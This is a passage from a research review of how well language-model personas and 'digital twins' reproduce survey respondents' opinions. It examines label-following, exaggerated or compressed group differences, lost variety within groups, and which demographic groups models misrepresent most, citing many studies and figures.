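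To check that these attributes affected the answers, the researchers withheld the three most influential ones for each question, either by deleting the lines or by replacing the values with "Not recorded". The variation explained by the persona fell from 0.427 to 0.230 with deletion and 0.219 with replacement, so the drop came mainly from the lost information rather than the shorter prompt. The other 28 attributes gained some influence but compensated for only 14–19% of what the missing three had contributed.

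GPT-5-mini's answers became more uniform when the persona included less information, with the average share of the most common option rising from 45% to 55%. A person who knows less about someone would normally be less sure what that person thinks. In an earlier run that removed only the strongest attribute, the second-strongest took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. The effect varied by subject. Answers about life satisfaction lost about nine-tenths of their persona-driven variation, while answers about admitting immigrants of another ethnic group came to depend more on the persona.

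Suchecki and Florès compare the model to a judge who always applies the same rule to a few cues. The comparison describes only the model's answers, and they did not examine its internal computation.

### Does the answer come from the label or the person?

The profile and the earlier answers in a digital twin's prompt normally describe the same person, so when the model correctly reproduces a difference between rich and poor respondents, it could be using either. If it mainly uses the profile, it is label-following.

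Wang and colleagues separated the two by pairing some respondents' answers with other respondents' profiles. They used 1,000 respondents and 63 questions from a Pew survey on economic inequality, and 1,513 respondents and 27 questions from the US part of an International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) survey on national identity. Each prompt contained eight of a respondent's answers to other questions. Depending on the version of the experiment, the researchers added nothing else, the respondent's own 15-item profile, or the profile of another respondent chosen at random. The last version might combine a retired Catholic man's answers with a young atheist woman's profile.

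They then sorted the predictions from the mixed-up prompts in two ways, by the profile in the prompt and by the attributes of the real person who had given the eight answers. Group differences should appear when sorting by the real person if a model relied on the answers, and when sorting by the profile if it relied on the profile. The team checked this against about 1,300 group differences in each survey, all of at least 5 points and statistically clear in the human data. The figures for language models are medians across eleven open-weight models.

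| Predictions and how the researchers grouped them | Pew: human differences reproduced | ISSP: human differences reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, by the label in the prompt | 36% | 25% |
| Language models, by the real person | 12% | 12% |
| Regression, by the real person | 27% | 15% |

As a control, the researchers took predictions made without any profile and grouped them by the randomly assigned labels. This reproduced only about 1% of the differences, so the grouping itself did not create the pattern.

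For example, real respondents with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000–50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the mixed-up predictions, the difference was 51 points when grouped by the income stated in the prompt, but 2 points when grouped by the respondents' actual incomes. The models were given eight answers from each real person, but those answers had almost no effect on this difference.

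Models probably don't rely on the explicit label only to resolve the contradiction in an unusual prompt, because earlier answers also added little when the profile was truthful. Seven models that the team also ran without any earlier answers reproduced 40% of the Pew differences from a person's own profile alone. Adding eight of the person's answers raised this only to 42%. The answers did contain relevant information, since the median across all eleven models was 23% with the answers alone. Adding a stranger's profile cut that to 12%.

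Language models are not the only models that follow labels, and some label-following is good prediction. Income predicts who owns shares, so any good statistical model would use it and would go wrong if given a false income. Wang and colleagues also tested this by fitting a regression for each question to other respondents' answers, using the same eight earlier answers and the same profile items. When they gave the regression the mixed-up profiles, it followed the labels too.

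The regression still made more use of the information about each person. Grouped by the real person, its predictions reproduced 27% of the differences in the Pew survey, compared with 12% for the language models. In the ISSP, the gap was only 3 percentage points. The comparison also favors the regression because it was trained on human answers to the question it was predicting, and no such answers exist for a new question. The result therefore shows that the prompts contained information about the person that the language models did not use, but a model not trained on the question might not have been able to use all of it.

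A model that follows the label can also get the size of the difference wrong, and most of the differences these models produced were too small.

### Possible causes

A persona prompt produces the typical answer partly because of how the software picks from the model's probabilities. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, and the model's probabilities match these figures exactly. If the software always picks the most likely answer, everyone in the first synthetic group supports the policy and nobody in the second does. Gemini ran at temperature zero, which has roughly this effect. But GPT-5-mini ran at a temperature of 1, which allows less likely answers, and the persona explained an even larger share of the variation in its answers. Its probabilities must have been too concentrated before the software picked an answer.

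**How training text describes groups.** Much of what a model learns about retired Catholics or Mexican Americans plausibly comes from text written about them, which may dwell on what makes a group distinctive. The evidence for this is indirect. Wang and colleagues found that language models sometimes reversed the real difference between ethnic groups in cases where the researchers' regression did not. They consider this consistent with associations learned from text, but they did not examine any training text. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that when models described themselves as Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas, the descriptions were less varied and contained more words that marked the group than those for other ethnic groups. This shows that the output was stereotyped but does not identify the cause. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on different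 descriptions of a group.

Developers first train a *base model* to predict text. In *post-training*, the model then usually imitates example answers and learns from people's judgments about which of two answers is better (*preference training*). There is good experimental evidence that post-training narrows what models produce.

Jang and colleagues asked models to choose between options in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured how far the proportions in 200 answers were from the target. In all three model families, the post-trained model did worse than its base model. For OLMo 2, whose developers released the model from every training stage, the total variation distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training to imitate examples, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Further training did not always increase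 the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 with further training on code did slightly better than its base model (0.17 against 0.20), while the version trained to follow instructions had a distance of 0.54.

Preference training often gets the blame for narrow outputs, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why it could cause them. Suppose there are two possible outputs, A and B, and a share *p* of people prefer A. In the standard method, the best possible result of training has these odds:

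new odds of A = old odds of A × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

The number β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behavior. If the model starts out equally likely to answer A or B, 60% of people prefer A, and β is 0.1, the odds of it answering A become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, which is a 98% probability. Judges' tastes may add to this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that people tend to prefer the more conventional of two equally correct answers, so training on their judgments would favor typical answers.

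Preference training cannot be the only cause. Jang and colleagues saw the same narrowing in a Mistral model whose developers say it was trained on examples, without learning from human feedback. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training on examples can make outputs more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. Any training that rewards a single best answer is a likely cause, but nobody has isolated its effect.

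*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of what this means for personas. It compared three base models with their post-trained versions by having them answer 59 economic questions in their own words as members of six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. The base models' answers were closer to the human distributions for every group. Differences between groups were about 70% as large as the real ones in the base models' answers, and roughly twice as large in the post-trained models' answers. If stereotypes in the training text were enough to produce caricatures, the base models should have produced them too. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of model need different prompts, and it covers only economics.

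Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training may give a model one fixed character, the helpful assistant, so that a prompt to answer as a Democrat produces the assistant's impression of one. They also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training just makes outputs less random. The simpler account may well be enough, since the arithmetic above shows that reduced randomness turns a modest group difference into an extreme one without any assistant character.

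Using base models does not readily solve the problem of answers that vary too little. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) presented each of its made-up cases to models 200 times. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied less than people's, but base models gave many more invalid answers, and their valid answers were unstable.

**Persona details written by a model.** Some projects ask a language model to add an occupation, a personality or a life story to a bare profile. These details can reflect the model's own associations. *The Personality Trap* (2026), in which five models invented people to fit personality test results, warns that this may activate stereotypes when the model also chooses the person's demographic attributes.

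The effect on opinions is less certain. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, invented personas improved the median model's population estimates only when the prompt gave four basic attributes. Using nine, including exact age, occupation and city, made the estimates worse than using no profile. But results varied by model, with six getting worse and four better, and the extra details were short entries in a list, not written biographies. Over-determination can also occur without generated detail, as in Suchecki and Florès's study, which used only attributes that real people had reported so that no model could make the personas more coherent than the people they described.

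Adding accurate detail may not fix the problem either. Suchecki and Florès cite an analysis of digital twins in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers added. But Park, Zou and colleagues used two-hour interviews, which did improve predictions of survey answers, so the kind of information may matter more than the amount.

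## Exaggerated, compressed and reversed differences between groups

If a persona determines the answer too strongly, synthetic groups should differ from each other more than real groups do. Several careful studies find this. Others find that synthetic groups differ too little or in the wrong direction. Some of this disagreement arises because the studies measure different things, so it helps to distinguish four errors first.

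### Four errors in numbers

Suppose two groups of equal size rate a policy from 0 to 100. Half of group A gives it 40 and the other half 80, so A's average is 60. Half of group B gives it 20 and the other half 60, for an average of 40. A synthetic version of the survey could go wrong in any of these ways (the numbers are made up):

| | Ratings in A | Ratings in B | A's average minus B's | Members' distance from their group's average |
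|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40 and 80 | 20 and 60 | +20 | 20 |
| Exaggeration | 50 and 90 | 10 and 50 | +40 | 20 |
| Compression | 32 and 72 | 28 and 68 | +4 | 20 |
| Reversal | 25 and 65 | 35 and 75 | −10 | 20 |
| Lost within-group variety | 58 and 62 | 38 and 42 | +20 | 2 |
| Exaggeration and lost variety | 68 and 72 | 28 and 32 | +40 | 2 |
| Compression and lost variety | 50 and 54 | 46 and 50 | +4 | 2 |

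In the table, *exaggeration* doubles the difference between groups, *compression* shrinks it to a fifth, and *reversal* makes B the more favorable group. *Lost within-group variety* does not change the difference, but the members of each group give nearly the same answers. It can also occur with exaggeration or compression, as the last two rows show. The overall average is 50 in every row, so checking only that average would reveal none of these errors.

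Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, found clear cases of models reversing a difference between groups. They used a loneliness scale from 3 to 9 to compare adults aged 18–34 with adults aged 65 or older in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. The younger adults were lonelier in all four countries. In Italy, they averaged 5.09 and the older adults 4.19. Mistral Small 4, given only a country, an age group and a date, produced averages of 4.80 for the younger adults and 6.03 for the older ones. It was roughly right about the younger adults but greatly overestimated older adults' loneliness, which matches a common stereotype. GPT-5.6 Terra also reversed the difference in Italy and Poland, but not in France or Sweden.

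### Evidence for exaggeration

Chen and colleagues measured how strongly group membership predicts an answer with a statistic called eta-squared:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Eta-squared is 0 if the group averages are identical and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within each group gives the same answer. For the real people in the table, the group averages lie 10 points either side of 50, so the variation between groups is 10² = 100. Members lie 20 points either side of their group's average, so the variation within groups is 20² = 400. Eta-squared is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.20. In the exaggeration row, it is 400/(400 + 400), or 0.50.

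Their *stereotyping index* is the model's value minus the human value:

Δη² = η²(model) − η²(human)

The exaggeration row scores +0.30. A positive index means that the attribute predicts synthetic answers better than it predicts real ones.

The team calculated the index for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models, using the General Social Survey and 16 questions from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. The median was positive for each model and prompt format, ranging from 0.026 to 0.104 on the US survey and from 0.030 to 0.136 on the international one (excluding a combination in which 85% of the model's answers were unusable).

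Confidence in banks is the most extreme case. The share of real Americans with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, from very liberal to very conservative. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in the real answers and up to about 67% in the synthetic ones, which gives an index of about 0.65. A reader of the synthetic data would think that trust in banks divides Americans along political lines.

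Eta-squared treats answer codes as quantities. This makes sense for "a great deal", "only some" and "hardly any", but not for unordered options, and only three of the ten US questions have ordered ones. So the team also used Cramér's V, which needs only a table of how many people in each group chose each option:

V = √(χ² / (*n* × (*k* − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if all groups answered alike, *n* is the number of respondents, and *k* is the number of groups or the number of options, whichever is smaller. V also runs from 0 to 1. For Sonnet giving single answers on the US survey, the median V was 0.152 higher than for people. The excess was distinguishable from chance in 22 of 40 combinations of question and attribute. The coding of the answers therefore did not create the pattern, though the pattern is not universal.

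Some of the smaller excesses may be due to the small simulated samples. The team simulated about 100 respondents per question but took the human figures from the full surveys. If 100 people in seven political categories answered at random, eta-squared would average about 0.06, or (7 − 1)/(100 − 1), because the averages of small groups differ by chance. That is as large as many of the median index values. Chance cannot plausibly explain the much larger excesses for confidence in banks and gender roles.

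*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing equal numbers of real and synthetic people. It also compares two human samples with each other to measure how much difference chance makes. The table gives the results for a US survey on climate, taxes, veterans' care and other issues, as multiples of the human value. The last column covers all three surveys in the study.

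| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol | Another human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 | 0.98–1.09 |
| Spread of answers within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 1.00–1.04 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 | 1.01–1.20 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's simulated parties are more than twice as far apart as the real ones, and their members are less than half as spread out. Both errors raise the share of variation that party explains. For Qwen, most of the increase comes from the exaggerated gap between parties, since the spread within them is close to the real spread. GPT-6.1 Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one request, while the other models answered them separately, so their results aren't quite comparable.

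### "Flattened" identity groups

In 2024, Angelina Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson published the best-known study of lost variety within groups, *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. It uses "flatten" to mean that a group's members sound too much alike. It is easy to confuse with the paper by Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku, which uses the same word to mean that the differences between groups are too small.

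Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson recruited 3,200 people and compared their answers with those of four models prompted to speak as members of 16 identity groups, such as Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. Participants and models wrote free-form answers to questions about, for example, what it is like to be a woman in American society today. The researchers collected 100 answers per group from each source and used four measures of how varied they were, including how much their wording overlapped and how many points of a five-point scale they covered.

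The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the scale. When asked about being non-binary, the models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. Non-binary participants raised complications that the models did not mention, such as using more than one set of pronouns. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its wording as varied as people's, but only because much of the text had become nonsense. Its answers were still less varied on the other three measures.

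The study also had people answer as members of groups they did not belong to. On several topics, the models' answers for non-binary people and people with impaired vision were closer to these imitations than to what members of those groups wrote. When prompted to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see images of the border. This error is different from lost variety, because answers could be varied and still sound like an outsider's idea of the group.

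Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute the lost variety to training that rewards the most likely text, and expect the loss to persist in newer models trained the same way. The explanation is doubtful as stated, since a model scores best in such training when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Post-training is a more likely cause, and the researchers suspect it in the GPT models. Their prediction has held up better, since the four models they tested date from 2023 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol also lost much of the variety within parties. Their study did not test whether differences between groups were too large or too small, so its results are compatible with both exaggeration and compression.

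### Evidence for compression and reversal

In their experiment with eleven open-weight models, Wang, Shan and Ku also found that most synthetic group differences were too small. For each of the roughly 1,300 clear human differences per survey, they checked whether the synthetic difference was also at least 5 percentage points and distinguishable from chance. They counted differences that passed as reproduced if they had the right direction and as reversed if they had the wrong one, and counted the rest as missed.

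With each person's true profile in the prompt, the models missed 55% of the real differences between groups, reversed about 5% and reproduced roughly 40%. The median synthetic difference was about a fifth of the human one in both surveys. The researchers' regression missed 19% and reversed none, and its median difference was 74% of the human size in the Pew survey and 55% in the other. Differences that researchers select for being large in a sample tend to be overestimates, so even a perfect model's median difference might be somewhat below 100% of the human size.

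For example, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that the federal government should not make reducing economic inequality a priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government has no responsibility to provide an adequate retirement income. Seven models had atheists more likely to say so than Catholics.

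The models reproduced 76% of the differences between groups in circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of those in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%. Among differences of at least 20 points, the models still reproduced 92% of those in circumstances but only 34% of those in attitudes, so the contrast is not fully explained by attitude differences being smaller and harder to detect. The researchers sorted the questions by their wording in an exploratory analysis, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the size of the contrast.

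Simulated respondents did better on a less demanding test. In the preregistered study *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), they correctly predicted which draft questions would separate groups, and in which direction, for three of the four attributes tested. That may be enough for a survey designer choosing between questions, but not for an analyst reporting how far apart two groups are.

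### Why careful studies disagree

The stereotyping index and the ratio of synthetic to human differences can give opposite results on the same data. In the last row of the made-up table, the difference between groups has shrunk from 20 points to 4, a fifth of its real size. But the variation within groups has also shrunk, to 4, the same as the variation between them. Eta-squared has therefore risen from 0.20 to 0.50, and the index is +0.30, the same as in the exaggeration row. A researcher could correctly report either that the difference is severely compressed or that group membership predicts the answers too well.

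This cannot be the whole explanation, because some studies find that the differences themselves are exaggerated. Bang and colleagues found party differences 1.4 to 2.2 times the human size across their surveys. Chen and colleagues also compared the highest and lowest group on each question. The median gap on the US survey was 1.3 to 4.1 times the human one, depending on the model, though small samples widen this gap too.

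Results also depend on which group differences a study examines. Wang, Shan and Ku examined only differences that exist among people, so their figures leave out differences that appear only in a model's answers. Chen and colleagues included such cases. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education were less than 5 points apart, but in Sonnet's answers the gap was 74 points.

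Whether a model appears to exaggerate a group difference can depend on which human sample it is compared with. The difference in loneliness between older and younger French adults was −1.00 in a randomly recruited sample and −0.52 in an online panel. DeepSeek V4 Flash produced a difference of −0.93, which nearly matches the random sample but greatly exaggerates the difference in the online panel.

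Recording only a model's most likely answer can turn a modest difference between groups into an extreme one. Wang, Shan and Ku averaged the probabilities that models gave each option, which avoids this problem, and they suggest that other answer formats might enlarge the small differences they found. Pew recorded one answer per person, and its simulated twins exaggerated group differences.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, show how much results can depend on the format used to obtain a model's answers. They asked three models to answer World Values Survey questions as typical members of 66 countries and regions. On a measure of how evenly answers spread across the options, people scored 0.77. The models scored 0.83 to 0.87 when they stated a distribution, but 0.17 to 0.51 when the distribution was taken from the probabilities they assigned to the options. On 37% of the questions,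 the two formats gave different most likely answers. The study did not measure whether differences between groups were too large or too small.

Li and colleagues compared persona answers with direct requests for an age group's distribution of loneliness scores, and found that changing the format didn't shift the difference between age groups in a consistent direction. In France, where the human difference was −1.00, the direct request changed Mistral's from +0.93 to −0.08, replacing a reversal with almost complete compression. It changed Terra's from −0.23 to −0.95, which is nearly right, but worsened DeepSeek's, from −0.93 to −0.37. Format can't fully explain exaggeration, since Chen and colleagues also found it with stated distributions, and Bang and colleagues found it when they sampled answers from the option probabilities of Qwen and Gemma.

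**Information in the prompt.** Including earlier answers in the prompt probably does not explain why the studies differ. In Wang, Shan and Ku's experiment, removing them hardly changed the share of differences reproduced in the Pew survey or in the other survey, where the share was 34% without them and 35% with them. Political labels are a more likely explanation. The US personas used by Chen and colleagues and by Bang and colleagues included party and ideology, while those used by Wang, Shan and Ku included neither. A party label may well prompt the model to give a full set of typical opinions, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Exaggeration can also occur without a political label, as it did with the World Values Survey personas.

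*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the persona affects differences between groups. The study simulated 300 people per country with several kinds of persona and measured how far countries' answers diverged from the average across countries. When the prompt named only the country, divergence was 184% to 501% of the human level. With detailed personas covering demographics, personality, beliefs and lifestyle, it was 14% to 59%. The models and questions were the same, so changing the persona was enough to turn exaggeration into compression.

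Some of the compression arose because the researchers drew the detailed attributes from the same pool for every country, which gave the simulated Kenyans and Germans similar lives and beliefs. The measure also ignores direction, so it would not change if two countries swapped places. Still, the detailed personas usually matched each country's answers best, so a researcher who chose a method by its accuracy within countries would often have picked the method that erased most of the differences between countries.

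In Wang, Shan and Ku, the median difference between groups on the Pew survey ranged from about 1% of its human size for Qwen2.5 7B to 85% for Gemma 4 31B. OLMo 3 7B reversed about 25% of the real differences and Gemma 4 31B about 2%. But the choice of model does not explain the conflict between the two studies, because Llama 3.1 8B exaggerated differences in one and shrank them to about a quarter of their human size in the other.

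Larger models did better than smaller ones in Wang, Shan and Ku's study, but no better and often worse in Chen and colleagues' study. This may be because larger models generally produce larger group differences. That would bring their results closer to people's where smaller models compress differences, and further away where smaller models exaggerate them.

Wang, Shan and Ku found the most compression in attitudes, but the studies that found exaggeration also asked mainly about attitudes, so the distinction between facts and opinions cannot explain the conflicting results. Models may instead exaggerate group differences when they strongly associate a group with an answer, rightly or wrongly, and compress them when they have no such association. This would fit the large party differences on political issues and the small racial difference on economic inequality, but it is a guess. Testing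 it would require running the same models on the same people and questions while changing one thing at a time, starting with the party label.

Without such a test, no general correction is safe. Halving every synthetic group difference would bring Bang and colleagues' simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones, but it would make most of the differences in Wang, Shan and Ku's data even less accurate.

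## Which groups are misstated most

Nobody can yet predict whether a model will exaggerate or shrink a difference between groups, but several studies have identified the groups whose answers models got most wrong. Their findings agree fairly well on race, education and income, but hardly at all on age and party.

Santurkar and colleagues studied an early version of this question in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They built a test, OpinionQA, from Pew Research Center surveys and compared models' answers with those of US demographic groups. According to Liu and colleagues, the models over-represented some groups' views and under-represented others'. Much of the study concerned default opinions, the answers a model gives with no persona in the prompt. Li and colleagues report that adults aged 65 or older were among the groups furthest from these defaults. Describing a group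 in the prompt helped only modestly, and some groups remained much better represented than others. The experiment with group descriptions left out age, so it does not show how well a model answers when told to be 70.

### Race, education and income

Taday Morocho and colleagues compared results with and without a persona for each group, using two small open-weight models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the whole sample and some of the groups. Picking options at random would match about 27%.

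| Group (approximate number of people) | Llama, no persona | Llama, persona | Qwen, no persona | Qwen, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (2,350) | 37.0 | 36.6 | 39.1 | 39.8 |
| White (1,500) | 38.0 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 40.7 |
| Hispanic (450) | 35.5 | 35.7 | 37.1 | 38.1 |
| Black (206) | 33.7 | 33.9 | 35.2 | 36.8 |
| Higher education (1,150) | 38.4 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| Lower education (45) | 32.9 | 36.2 | 33.7 | 36.1 |
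| Medium income (1,600) | 37.9 | 36.7 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| Low income (500) | 34.7 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 38.5 |

Overall, personas made no statistically clear difference to how often either model matched respondents' answers. But Llama gained almost 2 points for people on low incomes and lost more than 1 point for the much larger group on medium incomes, and the overall result doesn't show these opposite changes. Qwen also gained more for Black, poorer and less educated respondents than for White, richer and better educated ones. Taday Morocho and colleagues warn that personas can shift error from one group to another. In these comparisons, the shift mostly favored the groups that the models had matched worst, but even with personas, both models matched Black respondents' answers 3 to 4 points less often than White respondents'.

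The largest shifts are weak evidence because they are mostly in tiny groups. The 5.9-point rise in Qwen's match rate for the four farm owners, for example, amounts to about seven answers out of 124. Llama's match rate for people who had never had a job fell from 39.2% to 30.6%. This was one of the few changes that passed a significance test, but with more than forty groups and two models, chance alone would produce a few such results.

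The effects were also uneven, with little change on most of the 31 questions and the biggest swings on a handful. On confidence in the United Nations, both models matched people's answers exactly more often with the persona. Qwen's answers also moved closer to people's on average, but Llama's did not, because its remaining misses were at least as far off as before.

This evidence is limited because the models are small and the team generated only one answer per question, without testing other prompt wordings. Exact matches also measure individual accuracy, which can be low even when a group's percentages are right. The lower match rates for Black and Hispanic respondents therefore suggest subgroup miscalibration but do not prove it.

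*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared persona-based answers from three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Across all the questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

Small human samples may explain part of the higher error for some groups. Surveys usually include fewer members of minority groups, which can inflate the measured error. This is a weaker explanation for people with less schooling or lower incomes, who often make up a large part of a sample.

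The models' answers for groups were also less accurate than a rule that gives every group the survey's average answer. The earlier made-up example of groups A, B and C shows how this can happen. Real support was 50% overall. An analyst who assumed that the groups did not differ and assigned 50% to each would be wrong by 0, 10 and 20 points, or 4 points on average when weighted by group size. The synthetic answers were wrong by 2, 15 and 16 points, or 6 on average.

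The rule has an advantage because it uses the survey average, which comes from real people and is not available to someone simulating a new question. Suppose a model puts every group 12 points too high, and no real group is more than 5 points from the average. Even if the model gets every difference between groups right, its errors are larger than the rule's. But a uniform shift like this cannot fully explain the errors, because Ratto also found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most. They understated differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Two models could also misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question.

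On some questions about access to services and other daily experiences, the models erased real differences between groups. This is a little surprising, because Wang, Shan and Ku found that models captured group differences in circumstances, such as savings, much better than differences in attitudes. One possible reason is that a person's stated income is a good clue to their savings but a poor one to whether they can get a doctor's appointment. If so, we can't assume that models reproduce group differences accurately on "factual" questions in general.

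*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) also suggests that language models respond weakly to race. The study compared a model's answers with group results from Pew surveys and tested how the answers changed when the prompt described someone with an entirely different demographic identity. They moved by less than 2% of their error, which would be less than 0.4 points for a model 20 points away from a group's real answers. Race-based attributes had the weakest effect and depended most on the prompt's wording. Suchecki and Florès saw personas move answers far more, so the 2% figure probably depends heavily on the model and the prompt. A weak response to race would still help explain why several studies find large errors for Black adults.

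### Party, age and voting

Disadvantage cannot explain all the errors. Smith (2026) reports in *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* that Pew's digital twins did especially badly for Republicans as well as Black adults. Republicans are a large group in any national US survey, and journalists often write about their opinions, so a small sample or a shortage of text about them is unlikely to be the cause.

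Ideology was also a problem in the test of draft survey questions. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* reports that it was the only one of four attributes on which the simulation failed. In a pilot on an earlier round of the survey, the simulation got the direction of the ideological difference right on only 12 of 32 questions, fewer than the 16 expected from random guessing.

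The most detailed political evidence comes from Verasight, which sells human panels and so benefits when synthetic respondents do badly. But the company tried to build the strongest synthetic poll it could, and it published the wording of its prompt and questions, which lets others check the work.

That synthetic poll, called THESEUS, dates from June 2026. The team drew 1,000 adults from US census records and used regressions to assign each one a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote and other attitudes, based on about 15,000 earlier interviews. GPT-5.4 then stated a probability for every answer to 16 questions. Here are the average errors in percentage points:

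| Group | Average error |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.6 |
| Education groups | 7.6 to 9.6 |
| Independents | 10.4 |
| Republicans | 11.7 |
| Democrats | 13.8 |

Errors for racial and age groups were mostly in the high single digits. The overall error was smaller than any group's because the group errors partly canceled out. Synthetic Democrats and Republicans were both too close to an even split, with Democrats not leaning far enough left and Republicans not far enough right.

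This may be at least partly caused by the personas, though Verasight describes it as a bias in the language model's answers. Verasight fitted a separate regression for each political attribute, using only demographics and geography as predictors. Unless something else linked the attributes, a persona labeled Republican could easily receive a liberal ideology and a Democratic vote. The one persona printed in the report is a "very liberal" political independent who did not vote. Such people exist, but too many mixed profiles would pull each party's simulated answers toward the middle even if the model answered perfectly for every profile. In Tigre and Souto's terms, this would be "wrong WHO" as well as "wrong WHAT". Verasight estimates that assigning the attitudes accounts for about 3.6 of the 6.6 points of overall error.

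Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* is a stronger test in one way, because the model could not have seen the results. Five weeks before the November elections, the team generated 1,000 personas for each of 14 states with competitive Senate races. It matched them to the 2024 election result and to Pew's 2026 figures for party identification, then used GPT-6 Sol to estimate each persona's probability of voting for each candidate. The table compares these forecasts with polling averages from the same day.

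| Measure | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses. It combines a lean shared by all the races with errors that vary from race to race:

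(typical error)² = (average lean)² + (spread around the lean)²

The calculated spread of the errors is about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts and 5.1 for the polls. About two-thirds of the synthetic forecasts' disadvantage in squared error came from a stronger shared lean toward Republicans. Matching the personas to the 2024 electorate may have contributed, since midterm voters differ, but the test does not separate this from the model's own errors. The test also covered only fourteen races, the number of winners called correctly differed by just one, and the official count was still preliminary.

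The team compared its synthetic voters with subgroup estimates from the CNN Voter Poll. The correlation was 0.79, and most differences between groups were in the right direction but too small. The errors were largest among young voters, independents who leaned toward neither party and people who had not voted in 2024. Verasight describes these groups as lacking "a firm partisan anchor". A model can easily infer a Senate vote from a persona's party and past vote, but that inference is harder for these three groups. Some of the measured error may come from the CNN poll itself, particularly for people who rarely vote and are hard to poll.

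### How well the lists agree

| Study | What it compared | Groups with large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Taday Morocho and colleagues | Individual answers on social and political attitudes | Black respondents; less clearly, Hispanic respondents and people with less education |
| Smith | Digital twins' estimates of public opinion | Republicans, Black adults |
| Ratto | Groups' answers on seven topics | People with less education, lower incomes or no work; racial and ethnic minorities |
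| Verasight, June 2026 | Groups' answers to 16 mostly political questions | Democrats, then Republicans and independents |
| Verasight, November 2026 | Groups' votes for the Senate | Young voters, independents, people who did not vote in 2024 |

Black adults appear most consistently among the groups with large errors. They are in the first three rows of the table, and Verasight's first report, by Morris, also found large errors for them. Verasight puts the average error in that report at roughly 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents. In THESEUS, however, errors for racial groups were only slightly above the overall error and well below those for parties. The model did not make similarly large errors on how heavily Black adults lean Democratic. A model can estimate a group's votes well but still misstate its experience of health care or its trust in banks.

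The two studies that report results for education and income in detail agree on the direction of the errors. Results for party vary much more. Republicans, Democrats and independents have each been among the worst-represented groups in at least one of these studies, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed bias against any one of them. The variation is probably partly due to how the personas are built. A twin built from a real Republican's record and a census profile with a predicted party label test different things, although the results for both are labeled "Republicans".

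Age doesn't give a clear pattern either. Santurkar and colleagues found older adults far from models' default opinions, while the Senate test had its largest errors for young people. In Taday Morocho and colleagues' data, respondents under 20 had some of the highest match rates, at 39.0% for Llama and 41.4% for Qwen, though there were only 61 of them. Match rates in the same data were about equal for men and women. But Ratto found that models exaggerated differences between the sexes on some questions, so similar accuracy for two groups does not guarantee that the difference between them is right.

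The studies would disagree somewhat even if they had all measured the same thing, because each one examines many groups and reports the worst, and some groups come out worst partly by chance. Verasight and Taday Morocho and colleagues also report results by one attribute at a time. An average error for Black adults may hide a much larger one for Black Republicans or older Black men, or errors in opposite directions that cancel out.

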